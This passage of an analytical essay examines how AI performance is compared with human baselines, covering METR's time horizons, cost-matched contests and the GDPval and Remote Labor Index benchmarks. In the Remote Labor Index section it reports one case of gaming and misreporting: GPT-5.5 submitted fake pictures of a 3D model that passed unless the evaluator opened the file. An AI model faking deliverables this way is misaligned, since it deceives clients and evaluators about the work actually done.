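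The same round of tests included tasks that depend on judgment, and people did better on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives two examples. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. This may be partly because developers can train a model by trial and error wherever software can check the answer, as it can for most coding tasks. AI is therefore likely to be strongest on tasks that are easy to score, which are also the easiest to build a contest from. As a result, a collection of contests will tend to overstate AI's general ability relative to people's, even if each contest is fair.

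Some contests set limits only for the AI. For FrontierCS 2, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, deleted the most important code from the repositories of 48 published computer science papers. Agents then had five hours, with no internet access, to write better code than the original. In *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, Faisal (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 22.

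The authors had the full length of their project, probably far more than five hours, which makes the AI's wins more impressive. But they also had to find a problem worth solving and build everything around the missing code. The agent is given all of that and can assume that a solution exists, and its training data may even have covered the paper. The authors also didn't know they were in a contest, so some may have stopped optimising once their code was good enough to publish. The result is good evidence that agents can improve on published code, but much weaker evidence that they could have written the papers.

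### Security and persuasion

Contests can also take place outside a test environment. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten security professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university's live network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, beating nine of the ten professionals. Most of the professionals did better than existing agents.

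The gap between ARTEMIS and the other agents shows how much an AI's result can depend on the software around the model. Only ten professionals took part, so the ranking also depends heavily on who volunteered. Replacing two or three of the weaker participants with stronger ones could have moved ARTEMIS from second place to the middle of the field.

Researchers can score persuasion, which has no answer key, by measuring what people do afterwards. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with debate champions and professional canvassers. The AI was more persuasive than the champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations.

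Comparing the AI with two kinds of expert makes this result stronger. Debate champions are skilled at arguments but normally try to impress judges, while canvassers persuade strangers to donate for a living. An AI that beat only the champions might just have been better at a task they don't practise. Measuring donations also strengthens the result, because people may say that an argument has persuaded them and then do nothing. However, interpreting the ratio requires knowing how large the canvassers' effect was. If they raised the share of people who donated by 1 percentage point, an AI with three times the effect would raise it by 3 points, and most people would still give nothing.

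### Equal time, cost, attempts or tools

Researchers disagree about what should be equal in a fair contest. RE-Bench gave both sides the same number of hours, which is easy to explain but suits a computer better than a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully. An evaluator can also run many copies of an agent at once, so a limit in hours barely restricts the AI unless there is also a limit on computing. (Time horizons, the subject of the next section, use human time only to grade the difficulty of tasks.)

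METR proposes comparing people and AI agents by cost, using the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value at smaller budgets and people at larger ones. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two frequent contributors suggested in interviews that a 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

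Six agent runs started from a version that people had already improved 78 times. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 achieved a real speed-up of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR measured their programs again. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300, while METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 of work into the contest in total. None of the models was from the newest generation when the results came out in July 2026, so these horizons are out of date as a measure of AI.

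The human baseline in the NanoGPT comparison is also unreliable. Without a timed human attempt, it is an estimate based on what two people remember and on an AI model's estimates of how long each improvement took, and METR calls the figure highly uncertain. METR argues that an error in the human cost would affect all models similarly, so their ranking should stay the same. But the error would directly affect the claim that people become more cost-effective than the models at a particular budget.

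Even with good data, comparing the same two competitors can lead to several different conclusions. In the following invented example, a person gains 1% in speed for every $2,500 spent, while an agent gains speed quickly and then stops improving.

| Budget | Agent's speed-up | Person's speed-up | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1.0% | 0.2% | Agent, by a factor of 5 |
| $2,500 | 1.5% | 1.0% | Agent, by half |
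| $10,000 | 1.6% | 4.0% | Person, by a factor of 2.5 |

The expenditure horizon here is a little under $4,000. An evaluator could instead fix the result and compare prices. A 1% speed-up costs five times as much from the person as from the agent, but the agent may be unable to produce a 2% speed-up at any price. An evaluator who reports only one row or one price can make either side look dominant.

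In a review of such measures, METR (2026) points out that there is no crossing point once agents are ahead at every budget. The ratio of prices for the same result still works, so it is likely to become the more useful measure on tasks where AI has overtaken people. METR also recommends counting every cost, including experiments. In most of the NanoGPT runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the total cost, and leaving them out would have made the agents look several times cheaper than they were. Both sides should also know their budget in advance, since someone with a week to work plans differently from someone with a day. A person's progress eight hours into a 40-hour attempt may therefore be worse than what they would have produced in an eight-hour contest.

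Another drawback of comparisons based on cost is that if the price of computing halves, the agent's position improves even though it can't do anything new. This is appropriate for an employer deciding whom to pay or a criminal with a fixed budget, but confusing for a researcher who wants to know whether AI has become more capable.

Giving people and AI the same number of attempts matters most when they can check their own answers. GPT-5's score on FrontierMath rose from 29% with one attempt to 46% with 32, and each doubling added less than the one before. The review cites AlphaCode, an AI for programming contests, as a more extreme case. It solved almost no problems with one attempt, more than 15% with 1,000 and more than 30% with a million.

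People can't be given a thousand tries, so insisting on equal attempts usually means giving the AI only one. That limit is reasonable for multiple-choice questions like those in GPQA, where a program that guesses at random among the four options would eventually get everything right if it had unlimited tries. The limit is too strict for programming or for attacks on computer systems, where a failed attempt often does little harm and success is obvious. There the evaluator should let the AI retry as often as a real user would, and count every attempt against it.

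Equal access to tools is the hardest condition to define now that AI is an ordinary tool. METR generally gives the people it pays the same instructions and tools as the agents. In RE-Bench, the human experts were allowed to use language models, according to the forum post *WeirdML Time Horizons*, so their scores are closer to an AI-assisted baseline than to an unaided one. If experts and agents had used the same model, the experts' lead would measure what people added to the model instead of comparing people with AI. The agents' lead at two hours is also more striking because the experts could have asked a similar model for advice.

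To test whether AI has overtaken human ability, evaluators would have to prevent the human participants from using AI. That restriction gets less realistic each year and may handicap professionals who have reorganised their work around AI.

The rule for matching humans and AI should therefore depend on the claim being tested. Claims about replacing paid work require equal cost for the same quality. Claims about misuse require the time, money and number of attempts available to an attacker, whether or not a human expert would get the same. For claims about general ability, equal time and tools are a sensible default, but RE-Bench shows that a single time limit isn't enough, since stopping at two hours would have led it to report mainly that AI scored four times as high as experts.

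### What a win supports

When an AI wins a well-run contest, it has at least matched the people it competed against on those tasks under those conditions. This disproves any prediction that no AI could do the tasks. The result also extends to similar tasks that the designers could just as easily have picked, as long as they didn't choose the tasks by looking at either side's results.

The comparison extends less well to jobs. METR's baseliners are skilled, with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they come to each task without background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who has worked on the same project for years would often be much faster. The tasks also come with clear instructions and an automatic score, and much paid work has neither. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model on tasks with checkable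 answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, including the two models that lead its index of benchmark scores.

A contest between people and AI also doesn't measure uplift, which requires a different experiment. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two models and gave everyone eight hours to speed up the same program. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This result measures the gain from using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6, rather than the gain over working without AI. A contest in which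 the two models worked alone could not have shown this gain, because a stronger model may be harder to direct or may leave a person with less to add.

Inferring real-world harm from a test score is harder still. The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. An AI that beats 94% of virologists on the test can probably give better advice on a failed experiment than most of them. Trials with novices, rather than virologists' scores on a written test, are needed to find out whether a novice could follow that advice in a laboratory.

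## Measuring task difficulty by how long people take

Contests between people and AI show which does better at a particular task, but their results don't combine into a single scale, and a contest stops being informative once AI wins it easily. METR therefore also uses people to measure how hard tasks are. If skilled people typically need four hours for a task, METR calls it a four-hour task. An AI's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and placed GPT-2, a model from 2019, on the same scale as models from 2025.

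### Timing people

METR pays people, called baseliners, to attempt its tasks. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity who are new to the project. METR prohibits them from using AI on most tasks. It records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and pays bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners.

The tasks in the original study ranged from one second to 30 hours. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes 3 seconds, fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run about 30 times faster takes 8 hours. METR instead rates all the RE-Bench research tasks at eight hours, and an AI succeeds if it matches the average score people reached in about that time.

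For most other tasks, METR keeps only the successful attempts and takes their geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. Suppose three people succeed in 2, 4 and 16 hours. The task's length is then

(2 × 4 × 16)^(1/3) = 128^(1/3) ≈ 5.0 hours.

The ordinary (arithmetic) mean would be 7.3 hours, because the slowest person influences it more. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because people's times tend to differ by multiples, and because it better predicts whether an AI will succeed. METR estimates that switching to the arithmetic mean would raise its averages by about 25%.

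Suppose a fourth person gives up after 20 hours. METR drops this attempt, so its estimate of the task's length stays at 5.0 hours. But this person would probably have needed more than 20 hours, if they could do the task at all. Treating the attempt as a success at 20 hours gives a geometric mean of 7.1 hours, which is still too low because 20 hours is only a minimum. Survival analysis, a statistical method that can handle durations for which only a minimum is known, gives about 8.5 hours if people's times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Counting this one failure could therefore raise the estimate by 70%, but whether it should count depends on why the person gave up.

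### Fitting the curve

Each AI then attempts every task several times (about eight in the original study), and software marks each attempt as a success or failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, assuming that the log-odds of success fall linearly as the logarithm of the task's length rises. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones, so that 20 variations on one problem don't dominate the result.

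Suppose that for some AI the fitted line is

log-odds = 4 − 0.8 × log₂(minutes).

Each doubling of a task's length lowers the log-odds by 0.8.

| Task length | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4.0 | 98% |
| 8 minutes | 1.6 | 83% |
| 32 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | −1.6 | 17% |
| 8 hours 32 minutes | −3.2 | 4% |

A 50% chance means log-odds of zero, so log₂(minutes) is 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 and the 50% horizon is 2⁵ = 32 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, or log-odds of about 1.39, so log₂(minutes) is (4 − 1.39) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 3.27 and the 80% horizon is about 10 minutes. For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

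A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. METR examined GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning GPT-5 after a failure would therefore often lead to another failure.

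### From two seconds to 27 hours

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Over the six years between the two releases, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table gives 50% horizons for some of the models METR measured on both sets, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

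| Model | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 5 min (3 min to 10 min) | 4 min (2 min to 7 min) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28 min to 1 h 34 min) | 1 h (32 min to 1 h 46 min) |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) |

Weak models' horizons fell and strong models' rose, so growth looked faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

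Even the larger set was soon too easy. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model solves nearly all the longest tasks, there is little data for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. METR warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on version 1.1.

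In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold if they double every seven months. At the faster pace, a 27-hour horizon would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, in about nine and a half months. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had projected from their own trend that horizons would reach 167 hours between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

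The November update covers "difficulty estimation" as well as baselining, which suggests that METR estimated the length of some of the new tasks instead of timing people on them. In version 1.1, METR estimated the length of most tasks of eight hours or more, and successfully timed people on only 5 of those 31 tasks.

### Contractors and maintainers

How long a task takes depends on how much the person attempting it already knows. METR tested this on real work from one of its own software projects, comparing the project's maintainers, who know the code well, with outside contractors like those whose completion times it uses for its other tasks. In the four cases where METR had both times, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

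The difference affects how to read a horizon, because AI results on this work matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. In the clearest example, adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer less than 5 minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, while none of the AIs succeeded in about 30 attempts. Anyone who went by the maintainer's time would have expected the AIs to do well. Contractors often struggled because they didn't know the project's tools, whereas the AIs knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code.

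METR responds that its time-horizon tasks are self-contained, so prior knowledge gives less of an advantage than it did on this project. Even so, METR thinks its task lengths are probably longer than an expert would need for equivalent work in their usual job. If maintainers were also 5 to 18 times faster on these tasks, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to 1.5 to 5.4 hours of a maintainer's work. This lower range is rough because it comes from four comparisons in one project and the AIs were models from 2024.

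General skill also affects how long tasks take. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes tasks look shorter. METR says that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still. A horizon therefore describes an AI relative to a particular group, in this case capable professionals who are new to the project.

### Failed attempts and pay

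On METR's longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded and passed its checks. Kwa and colleagues excluded the failed attempts because many seemed to have little to do with how hard the task would be for an AI. Some people lacked the right expertise, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or interruptions. As in the ARC-AGI-2 tests, the pay scheme also rewarded people for guessing quickly or abandoning hard tasks.

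Leaving out failures still biases the results. The people who finish a hard task tend to be those who found it easiest, so their times understate how long a typical baseliner would need. Kwa and colleagues accept that this probably makes AI look less capable than it is, especially on the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) finds that accounting for the failures raises AI horizons by 28% to 47%. The right correction is smaller if many people quit for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

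The failures also make it possible to calculate a time horizon for people. Kwa and colleagues scored their baseliners by the same method as the AIs and got a horizon of only about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. By that measure, o3 had overtaken METR's baseliners by April 2025. Kwa and colleagues reject this conclusion because they blame the pay scheme for many of the failures and would expect someone with eight hours to have a horizon of around eight hours.

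*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, defends the comparison. It argues that even imperfect data on how often people succeed is a better guide than a fixed 50% target, because people also become less reliable on longer tasks. If people complete 30% of 16-hour tasks and an AI completes 40%, the AI is more reliable than people at that length, even though its 50% horizon is below 16 hours. The post estimates that, by its measure, AI will reach human-level horizons around 2026 or 2027.

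This argument is sound if the people tried as hard as the AI did. METR's baseliners often didn't, so the 1.5-hour figure is a poor estimate of human ability. The figure does show that METR's task lengths reflect the times of people who succeeded, who were often a minority on the hardest tasks. A better study would pay people enough to keep going, record why they stopped and report their success rate at each task length.

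Pay can also distort the times of people who succeed. People who earn more by taking longer have a reason to work slowly, or to overstate their time if nobody checks. This would make tasks look longer and AI look more capable. METR's recordings make it harder to overstate hours, and its bonus for finishing faster than others gives people a reason to hurry. Neither measure proves that people worked at their normal speed, because someone can work slowly without appearing to cheat. Estimates from METR's task writers would have the same problem if longer tasks paid more.

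### Estimated task lengths

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the task lengths in version 1.1 are experts' estimates. METR uses these estimates when nobody attempted a task or too few people succeeded. The missing times are therefore concentrated among the long tasks, which most influence the horizons of the best models.

In a March 2026 analysis, METR measured how unreliable task lengths are when they come from timed attempts and when they come from estimates. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of the task's typical time, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. A task that an expert estimates at 16 hours could easily take 4 hours or 64. Averaging three successful attempts reduces the factor of three to about 1.8.

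When estimates of task length contain random errors, the longest estimates are more likely to be too high than too low. A model that solves a "20-hour" task may have solved one that takes people 10 hours. METR estimates that correcting for this would shorten Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, though it considers the size of the correction very uncertain. Dropping failed attempts biases the results in the opposite direction.

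METR also argues that errors in task length have little effect on the trend. The lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so getting many of them wrong by a factor of two or three barely changes the slope. If every length is wrong by the same factor, the slope doesn't change at all, because doubling every horizon leaves the time between doublings the same.

An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the estimated doubling time. Suppose a model's horizon appears to rise from 1 hour to 16 hours in 14 months, which is four doublings, or one every 3.5 months. If the estimates for the one-hour tasks are right but the 16-hour tasks really take 8 hours, there were only three doublings, or one every 4.7 months. METR acknowledges this problem, and its researcher Tom Cunningham has pointed out that if estimates for long tasks are systematically wrong, METR could be misjudging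 how much progress accelerated in 2025.

### Two reanalyses

METR's curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's data on 26 AIs. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a curve whose slope could change to fit the data. They also used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from the AIs' results, and compared these estimates with human time.

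Human time predicted AI difficulty well overall, but between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people much longer were hardly any harder for AI. A rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian's models also predicted held-out results better than METR's method did.

Some of METR's observations may help explain the flat region. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that people often spent 25% to 75% of a 5- to 15-minute task reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. An AI reads instructions almost instantly, so tasks can differ in human time without differing much in difficulty for AI. Another possible cause is that METR's shortest tasks come from a separate collection, and METR has few tasks between about 15 seconds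 and 4 minutes.

This finding weakens the claim that horizons mean the same thing at every length. It matters less for current models, because their horizons are far above 30 minutes, where the relationship is close to a straight line again. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But the relationship could have another flat or steep region among tasks that take several days, where there is little data. A sudden jump in horizon there could come more from the tasks than from improvement in the AI.

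METR's analysis treats each task's length, measured in human time, as known exactly. In a robustness check from November 2026, ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons to allow for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and expert estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between baseliners would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

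If a model's measured horizon is 27 hours, an error of up to a factor of 2.3 means the true horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. That range matters a great deal to someone judging what the model can do today. It matters less for a forecast. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 2.3 in about 4.3 months, so the error would move the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only that much in either direction.

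ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gives harder tasks to stronger baseliners, but this is plausible because METR tries to match people with suitable tasks. If stronger baseliners do get the harder tasks, long tasks look shorter than they would if the same people had attempted everything, and horizons are growing faster than METR reports.

METR's checks show that the choice of curve and tasks also affects the measured horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which made its fitted curve shallower and raised its 50% horizon. If it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, even though it would have performed better. Excluding publicly available tasks cut its horizon to about 7 hours, mainly because it had done very well on the RE-Bench tasks. METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty in its results.

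### The cost of timing people on long tasks

The obvious remedy is to time more people on more long tasks, but this quickly becomes expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Two attempts at each would take

50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours,

which is more than the 2,529 hours of human work behind the whole original study. The post estimates that this could easily cost over a million dollars. At $144 an hour, the engineer's pay that Kwa and colleagues use in their cost comparison, 3,200 hours would cost about $460,000. But if half of the attempts fail after a similar amount of work, getting two successes per task costs about $920,000, before anyone has paid for designing the tasks.

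For month-long tasks, the same plan would take 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. Few professionals can leave their jobs for a month to attempt a test, and those who can may not be typical. The next generation of AI could also appear before the human results are ready.

Evaluators therefore try to predict how long people would take instead of timing them. METR's researchers sometimes base an estimate on similar tasks that people have completed, or on how long someone took to check that the task works. This takes little effort, but the estimates can be off by up to a factor of four, which is larger than the improvement between many successive models.

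Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to public software projects for which engineers had estimated the time needed. For models from the same period, horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the estimates were too low for the easiest repairs, because the engineers had in mind someone who already knew the code. Low estimates for these repairs would make weaker models' horizons too short and so exaggerate how fast horizons grew.

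Pay is another possible substitute for time, since jobs that take longer usually cost more. But on SWE-Lancer, a collection of real freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and how often a model completed it. A METR researcher says he still doesn't know why.

A sensible compromise is to estimate the length of every long task and time people on a random sample of them. The sample shows whether the estimates are too high or too low on average, and evaluators can then correct the rest. The sample has to be random because the tasks that baseliners choose, or manage to finish, are probably easier than the others.

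### What an AI with an X-hour horizon can do

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers and businesspeople share the chart of time horizons as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR gives several reasons not to infer from the chart that an employer can hand an AI every job shorter than its time horizon.

The first is reliability. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour job, and a person can check the result in one hour and does the job themselves if the result is wrong. The expected human time is 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 hours, which saves three hours. If checking takes four hours because the mistakes are hard to find, the expected time is eight hours and the AI saves nothing. METR notes that some jobs are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. In the invented example with a 32-minute horizon,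 the fitted curve reaches 98% at tasks that take people about one minute.

Time horizons at a 98% or 99% success rate are nearly impossible to measure. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, while all of version 1.1 of its task suite has 228. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% were broken, even a perfect AI would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

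Jobs also differ from METR's tasks in how "messy" they are. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as unclear goals, limited resources or the need to coordinate with others. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than 8, whereas they thought writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. For tasks of the same length, each additional feature lowered AI success rates by about 8 percentage points. But AI improved as fast on the messier tasks as on the others, so within the range METR tested, messiness seems to lower horizons without slowing their growth.

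Horizons in other fields can be much shorter than in software. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. An AI with a 10-hour horizon for software would then have a horizon of 6 to 15 minutes for those tasks. METR also doesn't count a collection of small tasks as one long task. It defines 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or AIs could work on them in parallel.

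Figures from AI companies suggest that the gap between tests and everyday work is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with 80% horizons predicted from models' scores on an index of benchmarks. The predictions were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the predictions, which aren't METR measurements, and part from differences in how the companies judged success and human time. But one would expect a gap in this direction if everyday work is messier than METR's tasks and the employees know their own projects well.

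A time horizon doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI. METR points out that doubling the horizon doesn't halve the human work, because an AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. Measuring the speedup requires data on how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and doing the rest of the work themselves.

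## Judging AI's finished work against professional work

Software can check the results of most of METR's time-horizon tasks, but much professional work is instead judged by a client or manager, who accepts, rejects or sends back a report, a drawing or a piece of code. Several studies therefore use a professional's finished work as the baseline and have people judge the AI's version against it. The judges can pick the better version, which measures preference, or decide whether the AI's version is good enough to use, which measures acceptance.

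### Blind comparison with an expert's work

In *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) measured preferences between AI and professional work. The benchmark covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer, such as accounting and software development.

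Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable that a professional produced in response. The average task takes about seven hours. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI published 220 of them.

For those 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and files, then ranked unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took them over an hour. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The grading was not perfectly blind, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

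The headline score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in October 2025, at 47.6%. Several generations of models have come out since then, and current ones would very probably score higher.

Because ties count in the AI's favour, an AI that only matched professionals would score slightly above 50%. For example, if they tied on 10% of tasks and each won half of the rest, the AI would win or tie on 55%. Counting a tie as half a win would put parity at 50%.

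Disagreement among the experts also pulls scores towards the middle. Two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, each picks the better deliverable about 82% of the time. Ignoring ties, an AI whose work was better on every task would then win only 82% of comparisons, and one whose work was worse on every task would still win 18%. (GPT-4o won just 12.5%, probably because experts agree more often when the AI's work is clearly worse.)

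Expert grading is slow and expensive, so some researchers use AI judges instead. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) did this for GDPval and found that three AI judges agreed with one another 72% to 77% of the time. This agreement doesn't show that they would agree with experts, because AI judges may share preferences. The automated grader that Patwardhan and colleagues built from GPT-5 agreed with experts 66% of the time, and did worse on deliverables from OpenAI's stronger models.

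### Whether a client would accept the work

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, measured whether AI's finished work would be accepted. They bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and added some projects from elsewhere. The 240 projects include architectural designs, video games, animations and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took over 100 hours.

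Evaluators see the brief, the input files, the freelancer's deliverable and the AI's. They put themselves in the position of a reasonable client and choose one of three ratings:

- The AI's deliverable is worse than the freelancer's, to the point that the client would not accept it.
- It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's, and the client would accept it.
- It also exceeds the freelancer's in overall quality.

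The automation rate is the share of projects that get one of the top two ratings from at least two of three evaluators. Despite the wording about clients, this means the AI's work has to match the freelancer's as well as satisfy the client. Unlike in GDPval, the evaluators know which deliverable a human made.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, at a time when nearly every AI deliverable failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would also agree about 95% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that evaluators would be consistent on borderline work, and the researchers expect agreement to fall as AI deliverables become more complex.

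The best agent completed 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, ahead of Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report on the benchmark's update. But Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. US export controls also interrupted its test after 218 of the 240 projects, though it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the rest.

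Part of the improvement came from the software around the models, which included a second AI agent acting as a demanding client. This agent opened the files, checked them against the brief and returned them for revision until it approved them or the money ran out.

AI judges performed poorly here too. After calibration on older models, they overestimated GPT-5.5's score by a factor of almost 3 and Opus 4.8's by a factor of about 2.5. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and an evaluator could detect the fakes only by opening the 3D model. An AI that can't use design software well enough to do the work often can't check it either.

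### Why GPT-5 scored 39% and 1.7%

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects. On GDPval, graders found deliverables acceptable more often than they preferred them, so the difference between preferring a deliverable and accepting it doesn't readily explain the gap.

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-examine the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human's. The experts rated about 29% of them unfit for use, including 3% that would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23% of cases, they disagreed with the first grader and preferred GPT-5's version. About half were acceptable but weaker than the human's. If GPT-5 lost 61% of comparisons and 29% of the losing deliverables were unfit for use, about 18% of all its deliverables would be unusable, and its acceptance rate on GDPval would be about 82%,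 twice its win rate.

Differences between the projects explain most of the gap. Graders considered 89% of the published GDPval tasks well specified, and the requests often include instructions for finding data and formatting the result. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The Remote Labor Index has longer projects and much more video, audio and 3D design. Its evaluators found that 46% of AI deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. In one typical failure, the AI produced an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

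Long projects are also a harsher test because one bad part can lead the client to reject the whole deliverable. Suppose a project has ten parts and the client rejects it if any part is wrong. An AI that gets each part right 80% of the time, independently of the others, completes only 11% of projects. Under the same assumption, the rise from 2.5% to 16.1% required the AI to improve from about 69% to 83% on each part. An acceptance rate can therefore stay near zero for years and then climb quickly, without any sudden change in what the AI can do.

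The human work in both tests is also better than average. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the experts who applied to write tasks. For the Remote Labor Index, freelancers offered samples of finished work, and the researchers kept only 240 projects after checking a larger pool for quality. Projects in which the freelancer missed the deadline or sent the client an unusable file would not be in the sample. The human score on this test is 100% by definition, much like the experts' score on GPQA Diamond. A new group of freelancers given the same briefs would surely fail some.

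### When reviewers reject good human work

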